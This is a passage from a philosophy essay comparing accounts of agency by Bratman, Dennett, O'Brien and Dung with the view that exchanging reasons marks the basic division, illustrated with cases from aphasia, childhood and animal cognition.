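Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats planning as central to human agency. People have limited time to think, so they settle some questions in advance. A woman who has decided to take the Friday train to Leeds works out how to get to the station and turns down a Friday dinner at home. Her plan has to fit her other plans, and she doesn't reconsider it whenever she has a free moment. Such plans let people coordinate with their future selves as well as with others. Planning doesn't require someone to argue with, since a lone sailor can plan to ration her water for six weeks.

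Planning also matters a good deal to the exchange of reasons. Imagine a man with such severe amnesia that he forgets every conversation within minutes. He can follow an objection and reply to it sensibly, so for those few minutes he is a discursive agent. But if he agrees to stop smoking in the kitchen, nobody can rely on him to do so. Bratman's division explains this problem better than discursivity does. It does less well with the six-year-old who argues about bedtime, because his parents can already reason with him even though he may be hopeless at planning a week ahead.

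### Dennett's ladder and O'Brien's cat

Daniel Dennett replaces the single line with four levels, most fully in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and those with bad behaviour die out. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat what is rewarded. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can try out an action in their heads first, so they can reject a bad one before it kills them. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools from their culture, including words and numbers. Each level adds a safer or quicker way to find out what works.

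The ladder has a natural place for Sheba, the chimpanzee who could choose the smaller pile of sweets only when numerals stood in for them, because she did better once she was given a tool for thinking. It also has a place for S.A., who could still use digits after he lost his grammar. Discursivity explains little about either case. But the ladder's top rung includes everyone who thinks with tools, so it doesn't distinguish a clerk who uses a calculator from one who can also explain the bill to an angry customer.

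O’Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, draws a line lower down, between agents that act flexibly for a purpose and those that don't. O'Brien imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly towards nectar although something plainly blocks its way. By contrast, when a large dog comes near, a cat stalking a pigeon gives up, lies down in the sun and waits to see whether the dog will leave. The cat can update what it takes to be true and hold back a desire. A child who reaches for an apple but stops because it belongs to her friend also recognises a reason as a reason, and knows that others might criticise her.

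O'Brien thinks that the cat and the child may still belong to one useful category, and that agents who recognise reasons are a special kind within it. Philosophers rely on such a category whenever they ask what an agent needs, beyond the ability to act, to be free or responsible. This is a good reason to keep it, but the cat and the child could have much in common and still fall on opposite sides of a deep division, as bats and mice do.

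The table sets these proposals against the four senses in which a division might be the most basic one.

| What the division rests on | Does it explain other differences? | Does it settle what an agent's states mean? | Does it settle how others can deal with the agent? | Does it settle who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | little about what agents can do | probably not | partly, since others can hurt or comfort it | no, because babies feel |
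| Caring which desire wins (Frankfurt) | self-control and inner conflict | no | only a little | partly, but people also blame wantons |
| Planning (Bratman) | a great deal | no | largely, since others can rely on its plans | perhaps necessary, but not sufficient |
| Ways of testing actions (Dennett) | a great deal | partly | little at the top of the ladder | no |
| Flexible purpose (O'Brien) | much of what animals do | partly | little, since others can't argue with a cat | no |

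Planning is the strongest rival to the exchange of reasons in the first and third senses. Promises, law and science depend on planning as much as they seem to depend on exchanging reasons, since nobody could keep a promise or finish an experiment without it. But planning doesn't make an agent open to argument. It may be impossible to talk a burglar out of a carefully planned burglary, even if his actions are easy to predict.

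None of the proposals offers a complete account of meaning. Frankfurt and Bratman assume that an agent's desires and plans are about something. Dennett and O'Brien describe creatures whose flexible behaviour is easier to understand if their inner states represent the world, but a tracking theory would still have to explain how they do so. Tracking theories are therefore a more serious challenge to Brandom than any of these proposals. It is also hard to believe that any one capacity is enough for responsibility. The addict who hates his addiction can explain why he should stop, and people still hesitate to blame him when he doesn't.

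### Five dimensions and no single line

If different divisions do better in different senses, perhaps no division is the most basic. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that one property can't do all the work that people expect the notion of agency to do. On his account, agency varies along five dimensions, and an agent can score high on some and low on others:

- **Goal-directedness** is the tendency to seek certain states and keep to them despite disturbance. Even bacteria have a little. Agents that compare the value of different outcomes before they act have much more.
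- **Autonomy** is the ability to act without being set in motion by somebody else and, at higher levels, to learn from experience instead of depending on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to change the world without help.
- **Planning** covers how far ahead an agent can make decisions that depend on one another. Scrub jays have some of this ability.
- **Intentionality** is the ability to act for reasons. Dung suggests that an agent has it if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them.

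With five scores, there may be no answer to whether a cat has more agency than a chess program. The cat clearly has more autonomy and efficacy, but nobody has to combine the scores into a total. The five scores also describe some people better than a single dividing line does. Dung mentions locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but can communicate only with her eyes. She scores very low on efficacy and high on the other four.

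Her case also shows that the five dimensions leave out the ability to exchange reasons with others. If her doctor proposes a drug, she can use eye movements to spell out that it made her ill last time, ask why he thinks it will be different now, and change her mind when he tells her that the dose is smaller. Intentionality comes closest, but a hermit who reflected on his reasons and never answered to anyone could score just as high on it. Dung could add a sixth dimension for how well an agent can exchange reasons with others. Children's scores on it would rise gradually, and S.A.'s would have fallen, but not to zero.

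Agents can differ along several dimensions and still be separated by a deep division. Temperature is a matter of degree, but water still freezes at a particular point. A defender of the division would have to show that when an agent begins to exchange reasons, many of its other abilities similarly change at about the same time. The studies of aphasia and of young children don't show this. S.A. lost most of his ability to argue but could still do arithmetic and work out what others believed, and three-year-olds can use language well before they can answer a partner's argument.
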